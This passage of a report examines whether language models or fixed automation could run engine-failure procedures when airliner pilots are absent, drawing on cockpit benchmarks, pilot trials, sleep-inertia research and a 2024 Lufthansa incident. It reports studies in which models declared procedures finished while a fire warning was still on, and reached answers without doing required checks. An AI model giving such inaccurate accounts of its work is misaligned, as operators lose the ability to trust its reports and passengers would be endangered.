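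*Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) suggests using fixed automation in ordinary conditions and a system that learns from data in complex ones. Fixed automation does the tasks its designers defined, and a pilot has to step in when something unforeseen happens, while a learning system might cope with some of those situations unaided. The researchers had no test results to support this suggestion in 2021. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads a Stanford University laboratory that develops cockpit assistants, drew a similar contrast in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* and said the industry still had "a long way to go" to make the newer systems robust.

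The 767's memory items for an engine fire suit a fixed program well because they name each control, and the main branch depends on whether a light is still on after 30 seconds. A language model's flexibility would be more useful if an engine vibrated without a fire warning, or if two failures called for conflicting checklists. A wrong diagnosis is also most likely in those cases.

### A cockpit that a model can operate

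*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on emergency procedures for two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. Its 12 scenario templates are based on the aircraft's handbooks and cover emergencies such as an engine fire or a failed alternator. The researchers varied details, such as which engine had failed, to produce 73 tasks from these templates. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs.

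The model acts as pilot monitoring. An imaginary captain flies the aircraft and chooses where to land, but gives no help after the opening instruction. The model can read instruments, set controls and look up information such as the weather. The simulated fire stops only when the model has put the right controls in the right positions. The simulator carries out dangerous commands without warning the model that they break a rule. A run ends when the model submits its work or has taken 48 turns.

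The tasks contain 259 safety constraints, and the researchers score the runs in three main ways:

- Safety-gated success is the share of runs in which the model meets every goal and breaks no safety constraint along the way. Correcting a dangerous action later does not erase it.
- Safety compliance is the share of runs with no violation, whether or not the model finishes the procedure.
- The measure called pass^3 is the share of tasks in which all three attempts succeed.

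Safety compliance figures can be misleading when no pilot is on the flight deck. Most of the constraints forbid actions, so a model that did nothing about a burning engine would break few of them.

### Shutting down an engine on the Piper

In twelve of the tasks, an engine on the Piper fails in flight. The model must first work out from the instruments which engine has failed. The handbook's steps for securing it include feathering the propeller and moving the mixture control to idle cut-off, which stops the fuel.

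Several of the constraints protect the right engine, which is still running. The model must never feather its propeller or cut off its fuel, even for a moment. It must not choose a target speed below 56 knots, the lowest speed at which the aircraft is controllable on one engine, according to the handbook. It must not set both fuel selectors to crossfeed, which feeds an engine from the tank on the opposite side.

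Unlike the constraints for an engine fire, the constraints for these tasks do not forbid closing the good engine's throttle. A model could therefore close the wrong throttle, reopen it and still pass. This is reasonable because a pilot can reverse that action within seconds.

When the model submits, the scoring program compares the aircraft's final state with the goals and checks the whole run for violations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol passed 35 of its 36 runs on these tasks, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max passed all 36. A run fails if the model shuts down the wrong engine, so the two models together avoided that mistake in at least 71 of 72 runs. That is a good result, but with so few runs, the true error rate could still be several per cent.

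### The scores

The table gives results for six of the 12 models. The last two columns show safety-gated success on the Piper alone.

| Model | Safety-gated success | Safety compliance | pass^3 | Engine failure | Engine fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% | 97.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% | 86.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% | 100% | 8.3% |
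| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% | 91.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% | 30.6% | 0% |

GPT-5.6-sol attempted each of the 73 tasks three times and succeeded in 159 of the 219 runs (72.6%). Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. It passed all three attempts on 39 tasks (53.4%), but would be expected to do so on only about 38% (0.726³) if its chance of success were the same on every task. On the other 34 tasks, it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs.

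This clustering is useful to designers because testing can identify the procedures that a model handles badly. However, running the model three times and taking a majority vote would not help much on those procedures, since most attempts would fail.

Across all 12 models, 1,604 runs failed. In 1,068 of them, about two thirds, the model met every critical goal, meaning the essential outcomes of the procedure, but left other required steps undone. In another 516, the model missed at least one critical goal. In the remaining 20, it finished the whole procedure but broke a safety constraint on the way. The instructions had warned the models that normal indications do not mean a procedure is complete.

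GPT-5.6-sol met every critical goal in 54 of its 60 failed runs, and so in at least 213 of its 219 runs (97%). A manufacturer could reasonably argue that this figure describes the model better than its 73% pass rate does. That depends on whether a pilot is on the flight deck, because a pilot can set a forgotten switch in a second or two, but with nobody there the switch stays wrong until somebody returns and notices.

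### Plausible reasons for doing the wrong thing

The low scores for engine fires on the Piper are the most worrying result for delegated shutdown. Yuan and colleagues partly explained them by reading all 557 failed runs of four models that show their reasoning. The handbook requires the cowl flap, which controls cooling air around the engine, to be open on the burning side. Three of the four models closed it because they reasoned that less air would starve the fire.

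Qwen3.7-Max gave this reason in all 11 of its failed fire runs. GPT-5.6-sol had the same score and may have made the same mistake, but was not one of the four models analyzed. The benchmark fails a run for a single wrong setting, so a score of 8.3% does not mean the engine kept burning in the 11 failed runs.

Other mistakes recurred across models. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, all four models opened the cabin vents to clear the smoke while the fire warning was still on, although the handbook says to wait until the fire is out. After an electrical fault, all four also left the first set of avionics on because the captain would need to communicate and navigate, but the handbook says to switch it off.

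When a propeller on the Piper turned too fast, three of the models shut down its engine in all six of their runs, although the handbook's procedure is to keep the engine running at reduced power. The models gave a sensible-sounding argument for this serious mistake. One cited a reading of 2,710 revolutions per minute, ten above the limit.

These shared errors also make a second language model less useful as a cross-check. If both models have learned that less air starves a fire, the second will approve the closed flap. The first officer at Kegworth gave his captain similar false reassurance.

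These errors declined more slowly than other errors as models' overall success rose. Yuan and colleagues compared the 20 tasks from the four templates in which shared reasons appeared with the remaining 53. For each rise of ten percentage points in a model's overall success rate, its success rate rose by about four points on the 20 tasks and 12 on the rest. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on the 20 tasks, compared with 80% on another 20 on which the weakest models had done about equally badly.

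A small omission can also keep a fire from going out, as one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run on the Cessna shows. The model cut the main power, closed the vents, discharged the extinguisher and switched off the other electrical equipment. But it left the standby battery armed because it reasoned that this was the normal setting, so the simulated fire kept burning. The model then checked the warning panel five more times, and each time the panel showed "ELECTRICAL FIRE". It decided that the warning had probably not reset, opened the vents, restored the power and submitted its work.

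Many other failures had no visible reason. In 54.4% of the failed runs that the researchers read, the model left out a step that it had carried out in another run of the same scenario, or set a control correctly and later moved it to a wrong position. GPT-5.6-sol left out the fewest steps, but in 88% of its omissions it had carried out the same step in another attempt at the same task, so it was evidently able to do the step, but not reliably.

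### Would the written checklist fix this?

An airliner's system would have its checklists stored on board, so testing models from memory may understate how well they would perform in practice. The next experiment should repeat the benchmark with the handbook supplied, but nobody appears to have published one. Supplying the handbook should prevent much of the error in the fire tasks, because it includes the instruction to open the cowl flap. It would probably help less with steps that a model carries out in one run and skips in the next.

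Experiments with office procedures suggest that AI models can still fall short when given a written procedure. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran 15,475 trials in which they gave four language models written instructions for business tasks such as classifying dangerous goods. In some trials, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In others, software released each new step only after the model reported that it had finished the previous one.

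When the models received the whole procedure at once, they used at least half of the expected tools in 76% to 95% of trials, depending on the model. Giving them one step at a time raised that share to between 95% and 99%. Using half the tools is a low standard for an engine shutdown, because missing one step can leave fuel flowing.

When AI models received the whole procedure for verifying business customers at once, each reached between 31% and 49% of its correct answers without doing any of the required checks. Giving them one step at a time cut this share to 8% or less. An aircraft system therefore could not accept a model's report as proof that it had secured an engine. The system would have to confirm each step from switch positions and engine readings, as existing electronic checklists do for many of their items.

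This control also lowered the three larger models' accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, because they could no longer look ahead. On one type of task with many branches, the share of answers backed by the required work fell by an average of more than 20 points across all four models. The method also made models follow a badly written procedure more faithfully. Engine checklists branch too, so the software releasing the steps would need a reliable way to choose the next one.

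*AgentLTL* (2026) uses formal rules about which actions must come before others. Software can check a model's work against these rules afterwards or enforce them as the model acts. Most of the violations in its tests concerned the order of steps. Enforcing the rules helped weaker models that would have stopped too early, without making their answers less accurate.

With controls like these, a fixed program again controls the sequence and the language model carries out individual steps. For the memory items in an engine fire, the model then has very little to do. The aircraft benchmark shows that a program can complete such procedures, because Yuan and colleagues accepted a task only if a reference program could meet every goal without a violation. That program presumably had the correct steps for each task, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it could recognise an emergency.

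Aviation knowledge tests are a poor substitute for testing models in a simulated cockpit. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested a range of models on 300 multiple-choice questions about regulations and airport operations. The best model scored 82.7%, compared with about 95% for a small, informal group of aviation professionals. Two models had similar scores on a knowledge test by Yuan and colleagues, but one succeeded more than twice as often as the other in the simulated cockpit.

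### Trials with pilots

Tests with real pilots have mostly measured whether an assistant helps them rather than whether it could replace them. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connected the language model GPT-4o to a simulated Airbus A320neo. Its software searched the aircraft's manuals for the ten passages most relevant to a failure and sent them to the model with flight data, the weather and details of nearby airports. The model gave advice but could not move any controls.

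Three professional pilots flew two scenarios, a suspected fuel leak and the loss of two hydraulic pumps on approach. They particularly liked the advice on where to divert. They also wanted the system to include notices about airports, the kind of information the lone pilot in the A350 study overlooked when he chose Lisbon. Pilots who followed the advice resolved the problem sooner, but three pilots are too few to show that the advice was the cause.

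The same Stanford laboratory later flight-tested an iPad assistant that searched manuals and emergency procedures. According to FlightGlobal's *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI*, 24 students at the Air Force's test pilot school flew a Learjet 25 with and without the assistant. The comparison could show how much such a tool helps a pilot diagnose an unclear failure, but the researchers were still analysing the results in early 2026. A smaller virtual-reality study, *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), compared eight pilots' performance with a checklist alone, with randomly varied guidance and with guidance that adapted to the pilot.

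European projects have come closer to addressing the absence of a pilot. DARWIN, part-funded by the EU, is developing a digital co-pilot for flights with smaller crews. Honeywell, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and their partners tested it on four flights in a four-seat aircraft in May 2025. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes test pilots acting out drowsiness, incapacitation and passenger illness. When a pilot pretended to be incapacitated, the system began an emergency automatic landing procedure. DLR does not list engine failure among the scenarios.

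DLR's *DARWIN* page says the flights confirmed that the system can reduce workload, but gives no figures. An earlier progress report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, was more cautious, saying the project used rule-based and machine-learning methods that were "not yet directly applicable in the safety-critical cockpit environment". The project aimed to keep the pilot in charge.

One DARWIN experiment varied how much authority the system had. DLR (2025) put 19 commercial pilots in a simulator with a display that divided tasks between the pilot and the automation. One version needed the pilot's consent for each change, and the other made changes without it. DLR's initial finding was that the display could support a pilot flying alone, but DLR did not say which version worked better. Even the more automatic version was designed for an alert pilot who could take a task back.

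Other trials did not test emergency checklists. In autumn 2025, DLR (2025) tested an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing with 21 commercial pilots. It helped them follow air traffic control instructions, make decisions in cruise and prepare to land. On a Merlin Labs test flight that CNN joined, an AI system listened to a mock controller and replied by radio, but a test pilot said "Authorize" before the aircraft turned.

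Airbus is also interested in language models and signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026. The first targets are documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne while the regulator moved towards AI requirements for specific areas of aviation. None of these projects is known to have let a language model shut down an airliner's engine without a pilot's consent.

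### With both seats empty

The benchmark is the best evidence on whether a language model could run the procedure alone, but it leaves out much of what makes an empty flight deck dangerous. In the test, an imaginary captain keeps the aircraft under control throughout. With no pilot on the flight deck, other automation would have to manage the thrust and the descent while the model dealt with the engine.

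Conditions in the simulated emergency also change only when the model sets a control, so a fire does not spread while the model works. GPT-5.6-sol used about 51 commands and queries per run, and the researchers did not test whether it could finish before a real fire did more damage. The tasks do not appear to include false instrument readings, which have led crews to shut down healthy engines.

The scores could be higher or lower on an airliner, because a jet lacks the propeller and mixture controls of the Piper's piston engines and has fire handles and extinguishers that the Piper's tasks do not include. Airline crews also skip steps, even with the checklist in front of them. But no pilots attempted the 73 tasks, so we don't know whether 72.6% is better or worse than a person would manage from memory.

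The scores are also dated, because developers have released stronger models since the test. These may leave out fewer steps, but no results for them on this benchmark appear to be public. The errors that the tested models shared give some reason to expect slower progress on engine fires than on simple engine failures.

Even so, a manufacturer could not use a model's 97.2% score on failed engines to justify letting it handle engine fires, where the same model scored 8.3% on the same aircraft. The manufacturer would have to test each procedure separately, including the different ways in which the emergency might begin.

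Supervised trials could easily miss this weakness, because a pilot who saw the cowl flap close would open it again and the flight would count as a success. Researchers would have to record the system's first choice, before the pilot corrected it, to learn what it would do alone.

A system working alone would also need a separate check on when it may end the procedure. In the Cessna run, the model ended the procedure while the fire warning was still on. A fixed program could have prevented this by keeping the procedure open until the warning cleared, though this would not have been enough on United flight 328.

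## How long would the machine have to manage alone?

If an engine caught fire while a healthy pilot was in a toilet on the flight deck, the aircraft would probably have to manage alone for one to four minutes. If the lone pilot had collapsed and the other pilot was asleep in a bunk, someone could be back in a pilot's seat within about two to nine minutes, but might not be fit to make decisions for 23 to 45 minutes. Nobody appears to have timed either emergency from start to finish, so these ranges combine results from separate studies with a few assumptions. They suggest that most of the delay in the second case would come from recovering from sleep rather than from walking back to the flight deck.

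### Five parts of the delay

The time the machine has to cover, T, is a sum:

T = n + c + r + s + b

- n (noticing) runs from the start of the engine failure until a system has detected it and, where this matters, established that no pilot is responding.
- c (calling) is the time it takes the absent pilot to wake, if asleep, and understand the alarm.
- r (return) is the time it takes that pilot to get back into the seat.
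- s (sleep inertia) is whatever remains of the recovery from sleep once the pilot is seated. It is zero for a pilot who was already awake.
- b (briefing) is the time the pilot needs to learn what has failed and what the aircraft has done about it.

The first three parts add up to the time until a person can move a switch, and all five add up to the time until that person can sensibly decide which switch to move. Recovery starts on waking, so if a pilot takes three minutes to reach the seat, s includes only the recovery time left after those three minutes.

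The time the machine must manage alone is counted from the engine failure. If the lone pilot collapsed ten minutes earlier and the aircraft detected the collapse, the colleague may already be in the seat when the fire starts. The estimates here assume the worst timing, in which the pilot collapses just as the fire starts.

### How long are pilots away?

Van Drongelen and colleagues estimated how long a toilet visit takes, including getting there and back. They allow 5 to 10 minutes for urinating, 10 to 15 for defecating and 10 to 20 for menstrual care. These are informed guesses. The estimate for urinating starts from animal studies, which found that almost every mammal empties its bladder in about 21 seconds. The researchers found no study of how long defecating takes. One of the two manufacturers they consulted gave five minutes as a typical break.

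In the researchers' late 2023 survey, 6,092 pilots said how long they usually go between toilet breaks in flight. The average was 2 hours 9 minutes and the median was two hours, so at least half usually go at least every two hours. A lone pilot's shift could last up to two and a half hours. Many pilots could go just before the shift and then wait longer than usual, but the standard deviation was about an hour, so some would have little chance of lasting. The interval rose slightly with age in most groups, so rostering younger pilots would not help.

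In an emergency, how quickly the pilot can end a toilet visit matters more than how long the visit would normally last. A healthy pilot can cut most visits short, but one with diarrhoea or vomiting may be unable to. Van Drongelen and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which bowel and stomach symptoms made up 75% of the causes of incapacitation among airline pilots in flight. They also cite cases of crew members collapsing on the way to or from the toilet. They therefore recommend that a pilot with such symptoms declare incapacitation and hand over at once. A designer can't assume that the pilot will return from every toilet break.

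### Noticing and calling

A healthy pilot in the toilet would learn of a fire as soon as the detectors picked it up, provided that the alarm also sounds there. It takes longer to notice that a pilot in the seat can no longer act. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 simulator study in which pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. If cabin crew checked on the pilot every 15 minutes, one of the substitutes they consider, a collapse could go undiscovered for almost that long.

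An automated system could probably detect pilot incapacitation sooner during a fire. In a quiet cruise, a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch anything for long periods, so inactivity is weak evidence of incapacitation. A fire bell requires a response, and the captain of American flight 383 called for the checklist about 21 seconds after the engine burst. If nobody had touched a control 30 seconds after the bell, there would be good reason to suspect that nobody could. However, a confused pilot might silence the bell and then do nothing useful, or do something harmful.

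The system can wake the resting pilot without first confirming that the lone pilot is incapacitated. Zon and Roelen assume that any fire would immediately alert the resting pilot, and a mistaken call would only interrupt some sleep. The system needs confirmation only before it takes a decision away from the lone pilot.

An automatic call would also avoid the pilot's reluctance to wake a colleague. Lone pilots in a DLR simulator trial hesitated to end the other pilot's rest even after they realised that the procedure required it. Four of the five reported high levels of fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (van Drongelen, Marsman and colleagues, 2024) found no study that adequately measured the effect of being alone in a cockpit for a long period, so nobody knows how much that would slow a pilot's response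 to an alarm.

### Getting back to the seat

The best available figures for the captain's return come from the A350 experiment. Niedermeier and Buch reported that, in its medical scenario, captains took between 1 minute 9 seconds and 3 minutes 35 seconds to get into their seat after the lone pilot's call. These figures are probably optimistic, because the captains were awake and had an escort.

On a real flight, the resting pilot may have to find shoes in the dark and walk through the cabin. If the bunk is outside the flight deck and the lone pilot is unconscious, nobody inside can open the locked door. The returning pilot would then need the emergency entry code, which normally works only after a delay. Zon and Roelen add that a security threat in the cabin could prevent the pilot from reaching the flight deck at all.

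### Recovering from sleep

Sleep inertia is usually the longest part of the total time. EASA had assumed an average of 30 minutes. *Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 70 studies to check this figure and recommended 35 minutes instead. Of the 45 studies that measured duration, 36 found that the impairment had gone within 35 minutes.

The 35 minutes that the researchers call an average is closer to a cautious upper limit. Three studies that tested people at short intervals after one-hour naps at night found that impairment lasted between 9 and 27 minutes. But a few studies found impairment after 47 minutes or even an hour, so a regulator that adopted 35 minutes would still be accepting that some pilots need longer.

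Almost all of this evidence comes from healthy adults doing standard tests in laboratories. Only one study used a flight simulator task, and its participants did the task after their sleep inertia had worn off. The evidence on decision-making, which matters most for a returning captain, is especially thin. In one study, people directed the response to a simulated wildfire, and most of the impairment had gone after 20 minutes. In another, eight of ten people failed a military-style planning exercise just after waking, and four of the ten could not cope when the situation suddenly changed. Sleep inertia may not have been the main cause, because the participants were short of sleep and were woken in the early morning, when people perform worst. A captain woken during a long night flight could easily have sleep inertia, be short of sleep and be working in the early morning.

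Pilots cannot reliably judge their own recovery. In 23 of 30 studies, how sleepy people felt did not match how well they performed. The review also compared people who had just woken from a nap with people who had stayed awake. In 14 of 21 studies, those who had napped did significantly worse at first, though most later did better. A pilot who sleeps during eMCO might therefore be fresher for the landing but handle an engine fire worse in the first half hour after waking.

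Some remedies look promising. Caffeine gum took effect within 6 to 12 minutes of waking in one study, and in another, loud noise removed the impairment completely. A fire bell might therefore help the pilot recover as well as wake up. Keeping naps to 20 minutes or less also works, but the pilot would lose most of a two-hour rest. Nobody has tested these remedies in an aircraft.

Pilots in eMCO would sleep longer and perhaps more deeply than they do in today's controlled rest, which allows 20 minutes for recovery. However, the review found that this may matter less than expected. Only six of the 12 studies that looked for a link between deep sleep and worse sleep inertia found one.

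### An engine fire soon after waking

Only one trial has exposed a newly woken eMCO pilot to a simulated engine fire. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested five two-pilot crews in DLR's Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. From 6:30, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the other pilot seat, wearing a mask, earplugs and facial electrodes that recorded the sleep.

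For three crews, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later, the right engine caught fire. The other two crews completed the planned rest of two and a half hours, and their fire began about an hour after the first officer woke. The table gives the average time from the fire warning to each event.

| Event | First officer newly woken (three crews) | First officer awake for an hour (two crews) |
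|---|---|---|
| Thrust lever at idle | 0.5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| First extinguisher discharged | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Second extinguisher discharged | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The researchers saw no real difference in how quickly the crews secured the engine. The warning took longer to clear in the first group, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but the researchers did not consider this step time-critical. Crews could complete a practised drill at normal speed minutes after one member woke, which is somewhat reassuring.

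However, the trial left out most of the delay that matters here. The researchers announced the airport closure before starting the fire so that the captain would not finish the fire drill while the first officer was still waking up. Every first officer was awake and in the seat when the fire began. The two newly woken pilots whose sleep was recorded had by then been awake for just under four minutes. They had woken from light sleep after an average of only 38 minutes asleep, so their sleep inertia may have been mild.

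One of the three newly woken first officers said he was not fit to act, so his captain did both pilots' work and checked himself as best he could. The captain succeeded but said it took more effort. If he had been unconscious, the only other pilot on board would have been this first officer. Another captain deliberately slowed down after the airport closure to give his colleague time to wake, and later wondered whether eMCO might encourage unsafe decisions of this kind. He had time to wait after an airport closure, but he might have been tempted to do the same in a fire.

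Five crews are also too few for a statistical test. DLR wanted ten crews, each flying both versions, but could recruit only five in ten months, partly because eMCO is so contentious among pilots. The researchers write that sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed, which would make their timings a weak test. But the 2023 review found that speed suffered at least as much as accuracy in 20 of 21 studies, so timing the crews was a more sensible choice than the researchers suggest. The trial still cannot show how often a newly woken pilot would choose the wrong engine, because that would take hundreds of runs.

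### Learning what has happened

In the A350 experiment, Niedermeier and Buch set aside five minutes for the briefing before the captain left to rest. The briefing on the captain's return was harder to fit in. In the medical scenario, two crews never held it and a third started but did not finish. In five of the nine crews, the captain began working before the 15-minute recovery period ended, so the last two parts of the sum overlapped.

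The returning pilot can sensibly start catching up on the flight while still recovering from sleep. Zon and Roelen want the pilot to use this period to study the aircraft's status, using a summary of what has changed, and to hold the full briefing only after any urgent actions. In the DLR trial, crews whose rest had ended early said they took longer to come together as a team, partly because the sleeper had missed more than an hour of the flight.

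If the lone pilot has collapsed, nobody can give a briefing, and the aircraft's own record, like the one the Cranfield prototype displayed, has to replace it. A good display could list the switches the system had moved. Showing what the pilot had been planning, such as an already approved turn around a storm, would be harder.

### The same fire on two timelines

The table applies the sum to a fire in one engine during cruise, in minutes and seconds.

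| Part | Healthy pilot in the flight-deck toilet | Lone pilot collapsed, colleague asleep in the bunk |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing (n) | 0:10 | 0:10 to 4:00 |
| Calling (c) | 0:10 | 0:20 to 1:00 |
| Return (r) | 0:20 to 3:00 | 1:10 to 3:35 |
| A pilot is in the seat after | 0:40 to 3:20 | 1:40 to 8:35 |
| Remaining sleep inertia (s) | 0:00 | 18:50 to 31:25 |
| Briefing (b) | 0:20 to 1:00 | 2:00 to 5:00 |
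| A pilot is ready to decide after | 1:00 to 4:20 | 22:30 to 45:00 |

All the figures in the second column are assumptions except the zero for sleep inertia. In the third column, the longest time for noticing comes from the 1971 simulator study, and the return times come from the A350 experiment. Total recovery ranges from the 20 minutes in today's guidance to the 35 recommended in the sleep review. The times for calling and briefing are assumptions, though the upper limit for the briefing matches the five minutes allowed in the A350 experiment.

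In the toilet case, the bell rings ten seconds after the fire starts, and the pilot understands it ten seconds later. A pilot who was washing their hands could be seated within a minute of the fire starting, but one who was less ready to leave might take three minutes. After a quick look at the displays, the pilot can start the checklist, but working alone and in a hurry makes it easier to choose the wrong engine. If the colleague were woken at the same moment, they would be able to help a few minutes later.

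In the other case, the designer's choices greatly affect how soon the colleague reaches the seat. If the bell rings in the bunk as soon as the detectors sense fire, the colleague could be seated in under two minutes. If the system waits up to four minutes to be sure that the lone pilot has collapsed, that wait alone could be longer than the longest return in the A350 experiment. Neither choice changes how long the colleague's brain takes to recover. If the colleague were one of the people who need an hour, the total would reach 70 minutes.

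The woken pilot would also face a harder job than any pilot in the DLR trial did. They would have an unconscious colleague in the other seat, possibly leaning on the controls, and nobody to confirm which engine to shut down.

This calculation doesn't work for SiPO because there is nobody to call. The machine would have to manage until the aircraft landed, and twin-engine airliners can be approved for routes that are more than three hours' flight on one engine from the nearest suitable airport.

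### What cannot wait?

The acceptable delay depends on the failure, and a depressurisation leaves the least time. Zon and Roelen cite FAA guidance that a person at 35,000 feet typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid loss of cabin pressure. A pilot in the toilet would need an oxygen mask within reach there. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the situation and put on a mask in as little as 15 seconds, which the researchers doubt is possible. They therefore assume that an eMCO aircraft would start the emergency descent by itself. Debris from a burst engine can pierce the cabin, so the same event could require an engine shutdown and incapacitate the returning pilot.

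Aircraft design standards give a rough measure of how quickly an engine fire must be dealt with. In the areas around an engine where fire is likely, fire-resistant parts must generally withstand a standard flame of about 1,100°C for five minutes, and fireproof parts must withstand it for 15. Five minutes is meant to give a crew reasonable time to recognise a fire and cut off the fuel. The fire on United flight 328 burned for about 19 minutes and the aircraft landed safely, so five minutes is not a hard limit. But a fire that still has fuel becomes more dangerous with every minute. The crews in the DLR trial pushed the fire button after about one minute.

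A healthy pilot returning from the toilet would usually be back within the five minutes, though with little to spare if the return was slow and the drill took another minute. A pilot who had been asleep might reach the seat in that time but could not fully wake up. The choice is then between letting the machine cut the fuel and letting a groggy pilot do it. Zon and Roelen accept that a pilot who has not yet recovered from sleep may help fight a fire on the instructions of the pilot flying. If the pilot flying is unconscious, nobody can give those instructions, and the groggy pilot has to make the first decision.

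Severe engine damage without fire is less urgent once the engine is at idle. At Kegworth, the damaged engine kept running at reduced power for almost 20 minutes. Strong vibration can damage the aircraft, so the machine should reduce thrust without waiting for a sleeping pilot to wake. It could often wait to cut off the fuel, which would give someone time to check which engine is vibrating.

In a simple flameout, the flame in the engine goes out and the engine loses thrust. Moving the fuel switch is then even less urgent, and the priority is to keep the aircraft flying. If the autopilot tries to hold cruising altitude on one engine, the aircraft will lose speed, so within minutes the automation must increase thrust on the other engine and begin a controlled descent.

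The next table ranks the four failures. Apart from the figure for depressurisation, the time limits are judgements and would vary with the aircraft's weight, height and damage.

| Failure in cruise | What must happen first | Time available | What could wait for a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid depressurisation | Oxygen masks and an emergency descent | 15 to 30 seconds | The choice of airport |
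| Engine fire | Thrust to idle, fuel off, fire handle or button | Preferably one or two minutes, and no more than about five | Starting the auxiliary power unit, the choice of airport |
| Severe damage, no fire | Thrust to idle | A minute or two | The fuel cutoff, unless vibration threatens the aircraft |
| Flameout | More thrust from the other engine and a controlled descent | A few minutes | Restarting or securing the failed engine |

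In all four cases, the choice of airport can wait a few minutes but perhaps not 45 minutes. At a typical cruising speed of about 480 knots, an aircraft covers 360 nautical miles in that time and could fly past the best place to land. Zon and Roelen want crews to prepare diversion plans before the flight. With a plan stored on board, the automation could turn towards an agreed airport, and the recovering pilot could change the plan later.

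### Would a fixed time limit work?

The nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many regulators and reactor designers, particularly in Europe, apply a 30-minute rule, under which automatic systems must keep the plant safe for at least 30 minutes after a fault without help from the operators. The safety case may not rely on (or "credit") anything an operator does before then. Some designs allow an hour for actions outside the control room because somebody has to walk there. US regulators have accepted earlier actions if the designer can show that operators will have enough information and time.

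The nuclear rule still lets operators act earlier, which makes it more realistic than the recovery period that most captains broke in the A350 experiment. Under a similar rule for aircraft, the designer would have to show that the aircraft stayed safe if the returning pilot did nothing for the whole period, but a worried captain would be free to act sooner.

The rule does not stop people from acting early and doing harm. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted. A newly woken pilot could similarly undo a correct shutdown or stop the remaining engine. An aircraft would need some way to check such an action, whatever time limit the regulator chose.

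A reactor also has the advantage that control rods can stop its chain reaction within seconds, and an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. Once shut down, the plant needs cooling but does not have to go anywhere. An airliner with one engine shut down is still using fuel, probably losing height and perhaps approaching mountains. Keeping it safe for thirty minutes would be of little use if it could then no longer reach an airport.

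Thirty minutes would also be the wrong figure for both timelines. It is far longer than a healthy pilot needs to return from the toilet, but shorter than the slower estimate for a sleeping colleague. A separate limit for each kind of absence would fit the evidence better, but the automation may be unable to distinguish them, since a pilot who leaves for the toilet may collapse there. The safer design would assume a quick return at first, then treat the pilot as incapacitated if they did not answer the alarm within, say, 30 seconds. From the start, the automation would need to be able to manage alone for the longer period.

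No manufacturer appears to have published how long its eMCO aircraft could handle an engine failure without a pilot. The manufacturers' figures for rest and toilet breaks only cover how long pilots are away. Zon and Roelen say the aircraft must stay under safe control until the resting pilot takes over, but they don't specify a time. Their aim is right, but engineers need a time to test against. By these estimates, an aircraft whose second pilot may be asleep should be able to fly without a pilot's help for at least 45 minutes with an engine already shut down.

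## Who could supervise the machine while no pilot is at the controls?

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 205 people on board flew over Spain for about ten minutes with nobody able to act at the controls, although it had its normal crew of two pilots. The Spanish Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission's report, *Incident occurred on 17 February 2024 to aircraft Airbus A321, registration D-AISO* (2024), times the events to the second and shows who noticed and how late.

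The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet from Frankfurt to Seville when the captain left for the toilet at 10:31:30. The pilots had just discussed the weather, and the co-pilot had seemed alert, but he had a seizure 36 seconds after the captain left. In less than a minute he had unknowingly switched off one of the aircraft's seven flight control computers, changed the mode of the weather radar and pushed hard on the right rudder pedal. The aircraft banked five degrees before the autopilot corrected the bank and stayed on the route.

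The autopilot came close to disconnecting. It disconnects if a pilot pushes the pedal more than ten degrees from its trimmed position, which takes a force of 450 to 500 newtons. The co-pilot pushed with up to 488 newtons. The investigators searched European reports from 2019 to October 2024 and found three cases in which a suddenly incapacitated pilot had pushed on the controls. The autopilot disconnected in two of them. Both pilots were on the flight deck each time, and the healthy one took over immediately.

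An air traffic controller had the first chance to notice a problem. Starting at 10:34:51, he called the A321 three times to pass it to the next sector and got no answer. Another Lufthansa aircraft then called the next sector, where a colleague addressed it by the A321's call sign, so the first controller assumed that the A321 had changed frequency.

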